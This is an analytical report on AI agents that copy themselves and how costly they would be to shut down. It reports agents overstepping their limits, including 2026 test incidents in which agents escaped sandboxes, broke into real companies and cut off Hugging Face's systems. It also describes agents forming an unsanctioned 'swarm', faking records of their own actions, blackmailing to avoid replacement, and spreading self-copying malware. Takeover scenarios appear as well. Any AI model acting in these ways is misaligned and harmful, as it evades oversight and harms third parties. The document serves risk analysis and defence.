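The cost of a shutdown depends heavily on the work defenders do beforehand. The easiest preparation is probably to find out who controls which computers and networks. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers, lists what an official has to know before giving an order: where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who can carry that measure out and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. Only the first has to wait for the incident. Cloud companies, GPU owners and network operators could give governments an emergency contact now and practise responding. The Conficker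 group took about three months to form, which would be far too long against an agent whose number of copies doubles every few days.

Legal preparation also saves time. Legislators could decide in advance which court handles an urgent order, what evidence it needs and whether officials may enter a private machine to delete a copy. The players in Smith and colleagues' game wanted a private channel to China, because governments that have already discussed a rogue agent are less likely to mistake one for an attack by the other side. They also saw a need for communications that would still work if the agent had got into the phone network.

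Backups reduce the harm to bystanders and can make it easier to search for copies. A hospital that can work for two days with its network disconnected can cut the connection at the first warning. The hospital has to keep its backups where the agent can't alter them and test in advance that it can restore them.

Automatic updates and divided networks make it harder for an agent to come back after a clean-up. For cheap household devices, the best time to act is before the sale, when a regulator can keep devices with preinstalled malware or open ports off the market by dealing with a few importers instead of having to reach millions of owners.

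Some of the players wanted robots and vehicles to have built-in physical shutdown switches that would work even if the software had been compromised, but others raised concerns about security and civil rights. An agent or a hostile government could try to take over a switch that officials can operate remotely, and the more machines the switch controls, the more damage a successful attacker could do. A manual switch on the machine avoids most of that risk, but somebody has to go to the machine to use it.

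## How an agent might begin to spread

Stolen computers and slow defenders matter only if some agent starts copying itself. In most of the replication experiments, agents did so because researchers had told them to. Palisade, for instance, instructed its agents to set up a working model on another machine. Such tests measure how often an agent succeeds when it tries to replicate, and a different kind of test is needed to measure how often it tries without being asked. AISI warns that even a perfect score on *RepliBench* wouldn't mean that a model would attempt to replicate spontaneously.

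An agent could begin to spread even if it rarely tried to copy itself. If agents tried in one task out of a million, succeeded in 10% of those attempts, and were given 100 million tasks a day, about ten attempts would succeed each day. A researcher who ran the agent ten times would almost certainly see no attempt. Ten runs without an attempt are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, so small tests can rule out only very frequent attempts.

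### Four possible origins

A person could release a spreading agent on purpose. Someone could steal or download a model, run it as an agent and lose control of it. An agent could also start spreading by itself, either because copies help with its assigned task or because it has goals that nobody gave it.

| Origin | Evidence that would identify it | Closest known case |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | An instruction to spread, ready-made copying tools, or payments that lead to a person | Researchers' own experiments, such as the Toronto worm |
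| Theft or download, then loss of control | A closed model's weights on outside machines, or an operator who tried to stop the agent and failed | Outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but didn't get its weights |
| A means to an assigned task | Instructions that don't mention copying, and copying that stops when the task is finished or made easy | The test incidents of 2026, though no model copied itself |
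| Ends of its own | Copying that continues after the task is over, or that gets in the way of the task | Laboratory tests of agents facing replacement |

A person could deliberately release an agent even if its model has no tendency to spread on its own. The model only has to comply, and people can train an open-weight model not to refuse. Some open-weight models are also fairly close to closed models in hacking ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them.

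Investigators could probably recognise a deliberate release if they captured one copy of the agent, since each copy needs instructions and is likely to carry the original ones. They would find it harder to judge whether someone who claims to have lost control by accident is telling the truth, because a person who released an agent on purpose has reason to say the same. That person's messages and payments from before the release would be better evidence than their explanation.

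Outsiders can gain access to a closed model without obtaining its weights, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), members of a private online forum began using the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, reportedly through someone who worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity reached beyond the contractor's environment. Cutting off this access would have stopped any agent the group had built on the model, but it would not stop an agent running on stolen weights.

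It is much harder to tell whether an agent is spreading for a task or for ends of its own, because it may do the same things in both cases. In its September 2026 study of its own incidents, Anthropic read the models' written reasoning, asked them follow-up questions, examined their internal activity, and reran them from chosen points with altered evidence. The reruns are the most useful of these methods for telling the two motives apart. If an agent copies itself to finish a task, it should stop when researchers make the task easy or cancel it. Asking the agent is less reliable. Claude Mythos 5, for example, was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

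Investigators who captured a full copy of a spreading agent could run the same tests, since they would have its weights, harness and memory. If the copy used a rented closed model instead, they would need the provider's help.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* is the best-known laboratory evidence of agents pursuing goals of their own. The researchers gave models from several developers harmless business goals, then either threatened to replace the models or changed the company's direction to conflict with those goals. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal. Many did so despite direct orders not to. But the experiments didn't involve copying, and an agent may resist replacement only because it can't finish its assigned task once it is switched off.

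### Agents whose service is being shut down

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports the most direct test of whether agents copy themselves without being told to. The researchers put agents in charge of an online service on Kubernetes, software that companies use to run many instances of a service across a group of machines. Each agent was itself one of these instances. It was told to keep the service continuously available and to take "appropriate measures" if the number of instances fell. An automated process then gradually removed instances. Nobody told the agent to copy itself, but it had the commands and permissions to do so.

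Replication here meant starting at least one new instance in the same cluster. For open-weight models, it also meant copying the weights. Closed models copied only their harness and settings and continued to call the developer's servers. The researchers also recorded whether the agent "escaped" by creating a separate group of at least three instances (a deployment) that the automated process wasn't removing. They also counted the runs in which the agent made more copies than the task required.

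They tested 18 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, which makes 21 versions. Each had ten trials.

| Model | Started a new instance | Escaped to a separate deployment | Made more copies than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 100% | 10% | 70% |
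| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, with or without reasoning | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B, Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 0% | 0% |
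| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

18 of the 21 versions started a new instance at least once, and 11 made more copies than necessary at least once. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half the agents have a strong tendency to replicate uncontrollably.

That conclusion is too strong. A human engineer whose service kept losing instances would also start new ones, and the researchers counted the task as complete when the agent escaped to a separate deployment. The figures in the first two columns therefore partly measure how well the agents did their job. The excess copies are more worrying, though an agent that keeps losing instances has an innocent reason to make spares.

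The researchers also ran a calmer version of the test, in which the agent only had to cope with a surge of requests. Claude Sonnet 4 made more copies than needed in 90% of runs under threat of termination, but in none of the calmer runs. The researchers see this as a sign that threats to an agent's survival can bring out risky behaviour. But Qwen2.5-72B did the opposite, making more copies than needed in all of the calmer runs and none of the runs under threat, and the two tests differed in many ways besides the threat.

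A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the threat of shutdown. The researchers gave four models the surge task and forbade them to use cluster resources. In another version, they kept the ban and told the agent it would be shut down and replaced if it failed.

| Model | Started a new instance: no ban | With the ban | With the ban and a shutdown threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
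| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The threat made almost no difference. Compared with the ban alone, o4-mini copied itself in one more run out of ten, which could easily be chance, although it also made excess copies in two runs, which the ban alone had reduced to zero. More importantly, two of the four models copied themselves in nearly every run despite the ban. The paper says the Claude models stopped replicating under the ban, but its figures show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

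In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by some of the same researchers, republished the termination test's figures for the same older models, although its other chapters cover newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The republished figures are not independent evidence, and they don't show how the agents of late 2026 would behave.

In December 2025 AISI reported that there was limited evidence of models replicating spontaneously outside controlled environments. The Shanghai results don't contradict this, because every copy stayed in a cluster that the researchers controlled. Many of the Shanghai agents arguably met AISI's definition of self-replication, which is making copies without an explicit prompt to do so, but they were carrying out an assigned task with commands they had permission to use. The Shanghai researchers saw no agent break into another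 machine to copy itself.

### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026 several agents left the systems they were supposed to stay in, though none is known to have copied itself outside them. The most serious case began when OpenAI gave agents 898 very difficult hacking exercises, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. From 8 July, some got around that restriction and went looking for the answers, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of servers and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and announced its involvement two days later.

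OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to agents that were trying to cheat and wouldn't give up. The 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already found the answers they needed, but they carried on for days because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers.

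The agents were supposed to work separately but left messages for each other on a shared internal system. OpenAI unknowingly deleted these messages when it rebuilt the system in early July. The agents had a new message board running by 8 July, a day after testing resumed. Some then stopped working on their own exercise and began collecting credentials and access for what they called the "swarm". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm.

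Anthropic then searched its own records. It disclosed three cases in July and a fourth in September, all from hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

| Model | Runs | What happened | Did it recognise that the target was real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and took user data | Yes, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise |
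| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | It kept concluding that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence |
| An unreleased research model | 1 | It broke into an unrelated company's application | Yes, eventually, and it then stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

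AISI had a similar problem in its own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs used Mythos 5, about a fifth of all Mythos 5 runs, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but he refused. Another agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

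All of these intrusions happened during tests, and none produced a population of copies that could keep itself running. OpenAI had started the many agents in its case itself, and could stop them by ending its test runs. In each of Anthropic's cases the agents worked alone, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents it describes.

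Still, some of the agents took several of the steps a spreading agent would need. They opened accounts, found working credentials and took control of other people's machines. Mythos 5 couldn't open an email account without a phone number, so it tried to find some cryptocurrency to buy one. Only text and accounts persisted from one run to the next, and an agent can pass these on far more easily than a model's weights.

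### Agents with conflicting tasks

In the experiment that ThaiCERT reported, agents that had to convert one shared program into different programming languages wrote software that copied itself. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives the details. Each run lasted four hours and involved three instances of the same Claude model, and the researchers did 120 runs with each model.

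All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. Their self-replicating malware became increasingly aggressive, and they disguised their programs as harmless or as another agent's.

The outcome of the conflicts depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. In other runs, all but one agent gave up. Many agents that made peace removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to step in.

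This is good evidence that agents can turn to self-copying software to do an ordinary task. Nobody had asked for malware, and converting a program doesn't normally require it. But the agents copied small programs that protected their work, not their own weights or harness, and they stayed on machines the researchers had provided. The researchers had also given them tasks that they couldn't all complete.

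### Badly secured tests or reckless agents?

One reading of the 2026 incidents is that the agents followed instructions and the people who ran the tests had secured them badly, and a lot of evidence supports it. The agents' job was to break into systems, and the companies had switched off safeguards that their customers' agents normally run with. Some of AISI's prompts mistakenly led agents to believe there was no permitted solution. OpenAI also had a chance to stop its test early when a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

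Anthropic favoured this reading in July, when it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. By September it instead attributed them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It said it had relied too heavily on what Claude claimed to believe.

Anthropic reached this view by reading the models' reasoning more closely, rerunning them and examining their internal activity. When it altered the record in the reruns to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Opus 4.7 did better in one respect, attacking much less often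 when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

Bad instructions can't explain all of AISI's incidents either. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, then attacked it anyway. OpenAI found that its research model had increasingly probed the limits of its environment during training, and that the training had rewarded this.

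Both readings are partly right. Poor security let the agents reach other people's systems, and recklessness explains what they did there. Recklessness matters more for spreading, because many agents outside tests have internet access by design and don't need a configuration error to reach other machines.

A reckless agent would still have to find copying useful. OpenAI's agents had little need to copy themselves because the company had already given them plenty of other agents to share the work. Extra copies might be much more useful to an agent working alone on a large job with a deadline, or to one whose service keeps losing instances. Nobody has tested whether the agents of late 2026 would break into another machine to make such copies if they hadn't been told to copy themselves.

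If recklessness is the most likely route, developers can reduce it. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems. Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI's agents rarely abandoned impossible exercises, and the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

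Better training would not prevent a deliberate release, however, and it would do little about older open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Has it happened outside a test?

No published investigation has confirmed that an AI agent started to spread by itself outside a test. AISI said in its August report on the GitHub incident that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records, mostly from its own tests and training, and found nothing as serious as the four cases it had already identified.

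A few reports come closer. Zhang and colleagues mention a badly configured agent that kept adding instances without limit on a user's own cluster, but they don't name the user or cite a source. Even if the story is accurate, the owner could have deleted the whole cluster. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired its experiment with conflicting agents, but it doesn't say whether that behaviour included self-copying software. The agent that set up a child agent over the Lightning payment network made a working copy outside a laboratory, but this was a demonstration of one copy on one server.

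The lack of a confirmed case is fairly good evidence that no large population of copies exists, since such a population would need a lot of computing power and would probably attract attention. It is weaker evidence against small or brief outbreaks. Anthropic discovered its January incident only in August, and the two affected companies it had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions themselves. These discoveries also depended on records of what the agents had done, which developers don't have for open-weight models running on other people's computers.

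## How the danger depends on the agents' goals

If an agent spread outside a test and removing every copy was impractical, the damage would still depend on what the copies did. Hardly anyone cared about the machines still infected with the Conficker worm, because it did so little.

Let H be the harm that the copies would do from now on if people left them running, and let C be the shutdown cost. If H is smaller than C, people lose less by leaving the copies alone. If C is smaller, they should pay for the shutdown. A society that knows both figures and acts on them therefore loses about the smaller of the two:

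loss ≈ min(H, C)

The cost of shutting the agents down determines how much harm people have to put up with from leaving them running, but it isn't itself that harm. The table shows three cases with invented figures.

| Population | H | C | Better choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies doing a harmless task, hidden on private computers | $20 million | $5 billion | Leave them | $20 million |
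| Copies that extort money and depend on one rented model | $5 billion | $20 million | Stop them | $20 million |
| Copies that extort money and run their own model on hidden machines | $5 billion | $4 billion | Stop them | $4 billion |

Halving the shutdown cost to $2.5 billion would save nothing for the harmless task, because that is still far more than the harm. It would save $10 million against the extortionists that rent a model and $2 billion against those that run their own.

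The smaller of H and C is only a rough guide to the loss. Any damage the copies do before the shutdown adds to the total. A partial clean-up may be better than either a full shutdown or doing nothing. If defenders could prevent 80% of the $5 billion in harm by spending $500 million, the total loss would be $1.5 billion instead of $4 billion. The people who would have to pay for a shutdown also aren't always the people it would protect. A cloud company might refuse to suspend its customers even if suspending them would save extortion victims far more than it would cost the company.

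### Five populations of the same size

We can see how much the goal matters by comparing five hypothetical populations of 100,000 copies each. Every copy runs on one A100 GPU, which costs about $36 a day to rent, or $13,000 a year.

| What the copies do | Who loses | Harm per copy per year | As the population grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn their keep lawfully | Competitors, and customers who get bad work | Close to zero | Harm levels off as copies compete for the same jobs |
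| Do a harmless task on stolen GPUs | The GPUs' owners | About $500 to $13,000, plus clean-up | Harm rises in step with numbers |
| Commit fraud and extortion | People and organisations with money or data | At least $13,000, plus repairs | Harm rises with the number of attacks, even if income doesn't |
| Attack infrastructure | Everyone who relies on it | No useful average | Harm depends mostly on the few attacks that succeed |
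| Seek lasting control | Potentially everyone | Close to zero until they try | Harm jumps once the copies are strong enough |

Copies of the agent that obey the law pay for what they use. Freelancers may lose work to them, but they would also lose it to a business that ran the model openly, so the agent's spread causes little of that harm. Customers who get bad work have a complaint more specific to these copies, because there is nobody to sue.

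Copies running on stolen GPUs do more harm if the owners needed those GPUs. In that case, the population takes about $1.3 billion worth of computing a year. If the GPUs would otherwise have been idle, the owners mainly pay for extra electricity. At 400 watts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $500 a year per copy, or $53 million a year in total.

Copies that rent their GPUs and fund themselves through fraud and extortion would have to take at least $1.3 billion a year from their victims. That is about 6% of the internet crime losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The total harm would be higher, because a victim who refuses to pay a ransom still has to rebuild its systems, so harm can keep growing after the criminals' income has stopped growing. In 2025, for example, claimed ransomware attacks rose by half but payments didn't.

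An average is a poor guide to the danger of attacks on infrastructure, since most would fail and a single success could cost billions. If each copy had a one-in-ten-million chance per day of causing such a disaster, the population would cause one about every 100 days. Actual disasters would be less regular, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same ways, and defenders would learn from the first disaster. But Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that a swarm can be dangerous without being perfect.

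Copies that seek lasting control would have good reason to do no harm for a long time, because an early attack would alert defenders. Until they acted, they might look just like copies that lawfully earn the money they need to keep running. Their number would matter less than whether they had enough skill, computing power and human help to succeed. No published test has come close to showing that an agent could take lasting control.

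### What past attacks have cost

WannaCry disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts and led the National Health Service (NHS) to cancel more than 19,000 appointments. *Securing cyber resilience*, a British government report, estimates that the attack cost the NHS about £92 million. Of this, £19 million was lost patient care and £73 million was IT work, nearly all of it after the attack. The government calls these figures approximate because nobody systematically collected cost data at the time.

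Researchers at Imperial College London counted only lost activity at the hospitals the worm hit directly, and estimated its value at almost £6 million. Alford reports in *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions* that these hospitals cancelled 13,500 outpatient appointments, including 139 for patients with suspected cancer. Neither estimate includes the cost of harm to patients' health.

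NotPetya was far more expensive, and most of the measured losses fell on companies whose own computers it never touched. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that reported losses from the worm, totaling about $1.8 billion. These companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, by a conservative estimate, and those who couldn't easily switch suppliers suffered most. Together the losses come to $9.1 billion without counting Ukraine, hospitals or government agencies, so the usual estimate of just over $10 billion for the whole attack may be too low.

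Russian military intelligence aimed the NotPetya worm at Ukraine and planted it in accounting software that companies there used for their taxes. The worm displayed a ransom demand, but its makers hadn't kept track of the codes needed to unlock the files, so they evidently weren't after money. NotPetya spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. An agent sent to attack one country could likewise do much of its damage elsewhere.

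The losses depended heavily on preparation. The shipping company Maersk took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, but its business volume fell by only 20% because staff handled the rest by hand. Its $300 million loss, which includes lost revenue, was roughly $6,000 per machine. At that rate, rebuilding 100,000 machines would cost about $600 million, though removing a copy of an agent that had damaged nothing should be much cheaper.

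Ordinary ransomware does its damage through many smaller attacks. Palmer (2026), in *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*, reports 1,073 victim organisations in August, with industry the worst-affected sector. If 100,000 copies of an agent each attacked one organisation a year, there would be nearly eight times as many victims per month.

Large companies face the biggest bills. Pogorelec (2026), in *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million*, reports that the median ransom demand on them nearly doubled to $2 million in a survey by the security company Sophos. The median payment was $1.54 million, about ten times Coveware's median for victims of all sizes. Of the companies that disclosed both the demand and the payment, one in five paid more than the attackers first asked for. Recovery took just under three weeks on average, and its median cost, excluding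 the ransom, doubled.

Estimates for a much larger attack are speculative. In 2017 the insurance market Lloyd's and the analysis firm Cyence described an extreme scenario that would cost $121.4 billion. Fortune (2017) compared this with the $108 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina. The "hundreds of billions" in Amodei's warning would be at least 20 times the usual estimate for NotPetya. He concedes that the break-in at Hugging Face caused minimal economic damage.

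### How crime and growth reinforce each other

Criminal income pays for new copies, which can commit more crimes. Crime can also make each new copy cheaper. In the illustrative budget, the population grew by 10% a day. If the copies used stolen GPUs instead of renting them, the same income would let the population grow by 25% a day and double in about three days.

Even machines too weak to run a model can bring in money. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced action against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. According to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese press account, the operators sold access to other criminals, and the devices took part in hundreds of thousands of attacks. A spreading agent could also sell access and spend the money on good GPUs.

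Criminals already reinvest their income to attack on a larger scale. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the ransomware gang CL0P exploited an unpatched flaw in 2021 to steal data from more than 100 organisations at once. The exploit reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware estimates that nearly a quarter of the victims paid and that the gang probably earned tens of millions, perhaps a hundred times what it had spent. CL0P had run five such campaigns by late 2025, but its returns had fallen since 2021, when many victims couldn't tell what the gang had taken and paid to make the problem go away.

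Guan and colleagues expect AI worms to widen the range of victims. Skilled human attackers can tailor an attack to one target, but their time is expensive, so they concentrate on valuable ones. A worm that runs on stolen GPUs could tailor every attack at no extra cost to the attacker, so even a small school might be worth attacking.

An agent may have no obvious motive to break into a hospital, as Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Ortutay, but ransom money would give it one. Some people are already using groups of agents for crime. Sabin reported that in September 2026, researchers at Google and Anthropic described several new cases, involving both governments and financially motivated criminals. In some cases, attackers who ran into Claude's safeguards switched to open models.

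Crime also creates victims who call for help. An extortionist has to tell the victim about the attack and explain how to pay, which gives investigators a payment address and often a copy of the software. But someone whose spare GPU is running a stranger's harmless program may never find out. Fraud is in between, because some victims take months to realise it has happened.

Whether crime speeds up growth on balance depends on how much each attack earns and how many copies the resulting investigation removes. Suppose an agent did as well as human gangs in 2025, when 28% of victims paid, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. If those who paid each gave the median ransom of $150,000, an average attack would earn $42,000. At the illustrative budget's $240 per copy, that would set up 175 copies, and an investigation would have to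 remove as many to cancel the gain. If the agent earned a hundredth as much, removing two copies would be enough.

Investigators who found a shared wallet or a common supplier might well remove hundreds of copies at once. The agent could protect itself by having only a few copies commit crimes and pass the money to the rest, but the payments would link the copies to each other.

Detection often comes too late for the victim. Pogorelec writes that most companies in the Sophos survey said their firewalls had identified the attack before the ransomware started, but the attackers still encrypted data in about half of those cases. A company that shares what it learned can still help the next victim.

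### A published scenario with mixed goals

A real population of agents might not share a single goal. Air and colleagues expect that even people with few resources may soon be able to release a spreading agent. Many people would then choose their agents' goals independently.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario posted on the forum LessWrong, explores where this could lead. It branches off from *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress. The first wave starts in mid-2026, when a company releases a capable open model. By November about 100,000 copies are running, with these goals:

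| Goal | Share | Copies | Why the group is that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money, lawfully or not | 70% | 70,000 | People give them money to start with, and income pays for more copies |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | Governments supply the resources |
| Various others, such as helping people or spreading a message | 7% | 7,000 | Curious people try things out |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | Defenders attack this group first |

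The predicted timing was wrong, since November 2026 has passed without a confirmed population of any size. The percentages are guesses, but there is a sound reason to expect copies that make a profit to be the largest group. They can pay for more copies, while the others depend on outside support.

Governments in the scenario can't remove every copy without shutting down most data centres, which would be too expensive. They instead target the most harmful copies, many of which fail to hide what they are doing. This is sensible when the cost of removing the whole population (C) is high and a small part of it causes most of the harm (H). But the destructive group never disappears, partly because copies from the other groups keep joining it. Most of its attacks fail, but it also attacks poorly defended targets that human criminals usually leave alone, such as disaster relief.

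Removing the worst copies first works only if defenders can identify them. In the scenario, defenders can identify the destructive copies because they attack things. Copies that patiently sought control would not reveal themselves this way, so governments following the same policy would leave them until last.

### When nobody is sure what the agent is trying to do

People can choose correctly between H and C only if they have a fair idea of both. If the agent is unfamiliar, they might have to guess H from a few captured copies and the population's behavior so far.

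Suppose investigators think a population of agents has a 98% chance of doing only $20 million of damage and a 2% chance of eventually doing $100 billion. The best response depends on whether they could still change their minds later.

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Leave the copies, and remove them for $100 million if they turn out to be dangerous | About $22 million |
| Remove them now for $100 million | $100 million |
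| Leave the copies, with no way to remove them later | About $2 billion |

Waiting is the best choice if the agent can still be removed later. If it can't, waiting costs about $2 billion on average, almost all of it from the 2% chance of being wrong about the agent. The ability to remove the agent later is therefore worth about $2 billion, even though people would probably never need to use it. This is why a high shutdown cost is dangerous even when the agent looks harmless.

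If there were no later chance to act, paying $100 million now would be worthwhile even if the risk were only about 1 in 1,250. The opportunity may not last, because an agent confined to one cloud company this week could be on thousands of private machines next month.

The weakness of this argument is that anyone can justify a shutdown by imagining a large enough disaster, and nobody can measure a 2% chance of something that has never happened. If the worst case cost $1 billion instead of $100 billion, it would need a probability of about 8% to justify immediate removal. So it matters what investigators can learn from a captured copy's instructions, memory, and behavior in tests.

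Waiting also works only if there is a warning before the damage. WannaCry disrupted those hospitals even though, as Alford notes, defenders thwarted it within 12 hours. Against an attack that fast, being able to shut the agent down cheaply would limit the harm but not prevent it.

Removing a harmless agent can also be a mistake, but it is usually easier to correct because authorities can keep the agent's files and restart it later. They can't restore what bystanders lost during the shutdown, which is a good reason to prefer measures that affect few other people.

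### Is spreading without permission harmful in itself?

Some people would object that no spreading agent is harmless, whatever its goals. Ortutay writes that agents operating freely on the internet raise alarming possibilities "regardless of their objectives". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* warns that an agent that copies itself without control can take up excessive resources and disrupt critical services, especially if it ignores limits on what it may use.

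The objection is right about agents on other people's machines. The owner of a hijacked server can't know that the intruder is harmless, so a careful owner has to investigate the intrusion like any other. An agent can also do serious harm by accident, as the Welchia worm did when it disrupted a military network while removing another worm.

The objection is much weaker for copies that rent their machines and earn their money lawfully. They may break a cloud company's rules, and nobody is accountable for their mistakes, but it's hard to name a victim who loses much. Among populations that do cause harm, the amount varies widely. For example, 100,000 copies running on idle GPUs might cost the GPUs' owners $53 million a year in electricity, while a single successful attack on infrastructure could cost 200 times as much. H is rarely zero because the copies spread without permission, but it depends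 mostly on their goal.

### Would a harmless agent hide?

Another objection is that an agent with harmless goals would have no reason to hide. It would stop when asked, so it would be easy to shut down, and only dangerous agents would be hard to remove.

An agent can't finish any task once somebody has switched it off, so even a harmless goal can give it a reason to avoid shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which agents used deception or pressure to avoid shutdown. The researchers deliberately put the agents in difficult situations, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had only been told to solve exercises, and that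 some of them faked records of their own actions.

An agent doing a harmless task on stolen computers has another reason to hide: the owners would remove it if they noticed it. Hiding is therefore only weak evidence that an agent has a dangerous goal. An obedient agent could also be hard to remove, because people may not know where all its copies are.

Openness is somewhat better evidence. If an agent told the authorities where all its copies were and stopped whenever they asked, C would be low and its goals would matter much less. But the authorities would have to check that the list was complete, because a population seeking control could reveal a thousand copies and hide the rest.

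## Whether a harmless agent that spreads would stay harmless

Leaving a harmless population of copies alone makes sense only if it stays harmless. Suppose an agent spreads in order to translate old books. Its task might give it reasons to do harmful things, the surviving copies might differ from the original ones, or someone might take over the copies and give them other work.

### Useful means to almost any goal

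The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully, because some actions are useful for almost any goal. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it would resist being switched off unless its designers were very careful. It would also break into other machines, copy itself and take resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means.

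For an agent that spreads, the argument needs four premises:

1. The agent has a goal that extends into the future, and it chooses actions that serve the goal.
2. Staying in operation and having more machines or money would help.
3. The help is worth the cost and risk of getting it.
4. Getting it harms people.

The first premise is false for many ordinary tasks. A copy that has to finish a translation by Friday has no use for a GPU after that. But a limited task doesn't always limit the effort an agent puts into it. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and then keeps recounting them, because each check makes success slightly more certain and uses up nothing the agent cares about. OpenAI's agents behaved a little like this when they carried on for days after finding their answers. An agent that pays $36 a day for its GPU has more reason to stop checking, if it treats the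 rent as a cost.

Copying changes the second premise because, as Bostrom points out, a program that can duplicate itself need not value any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue the goal. A harmless agent might therefore let defenders delete nine copies out of ten and then make more. Testing how one captured copy reacts to shutdown might not reveal that the agent replaces deleted copies.

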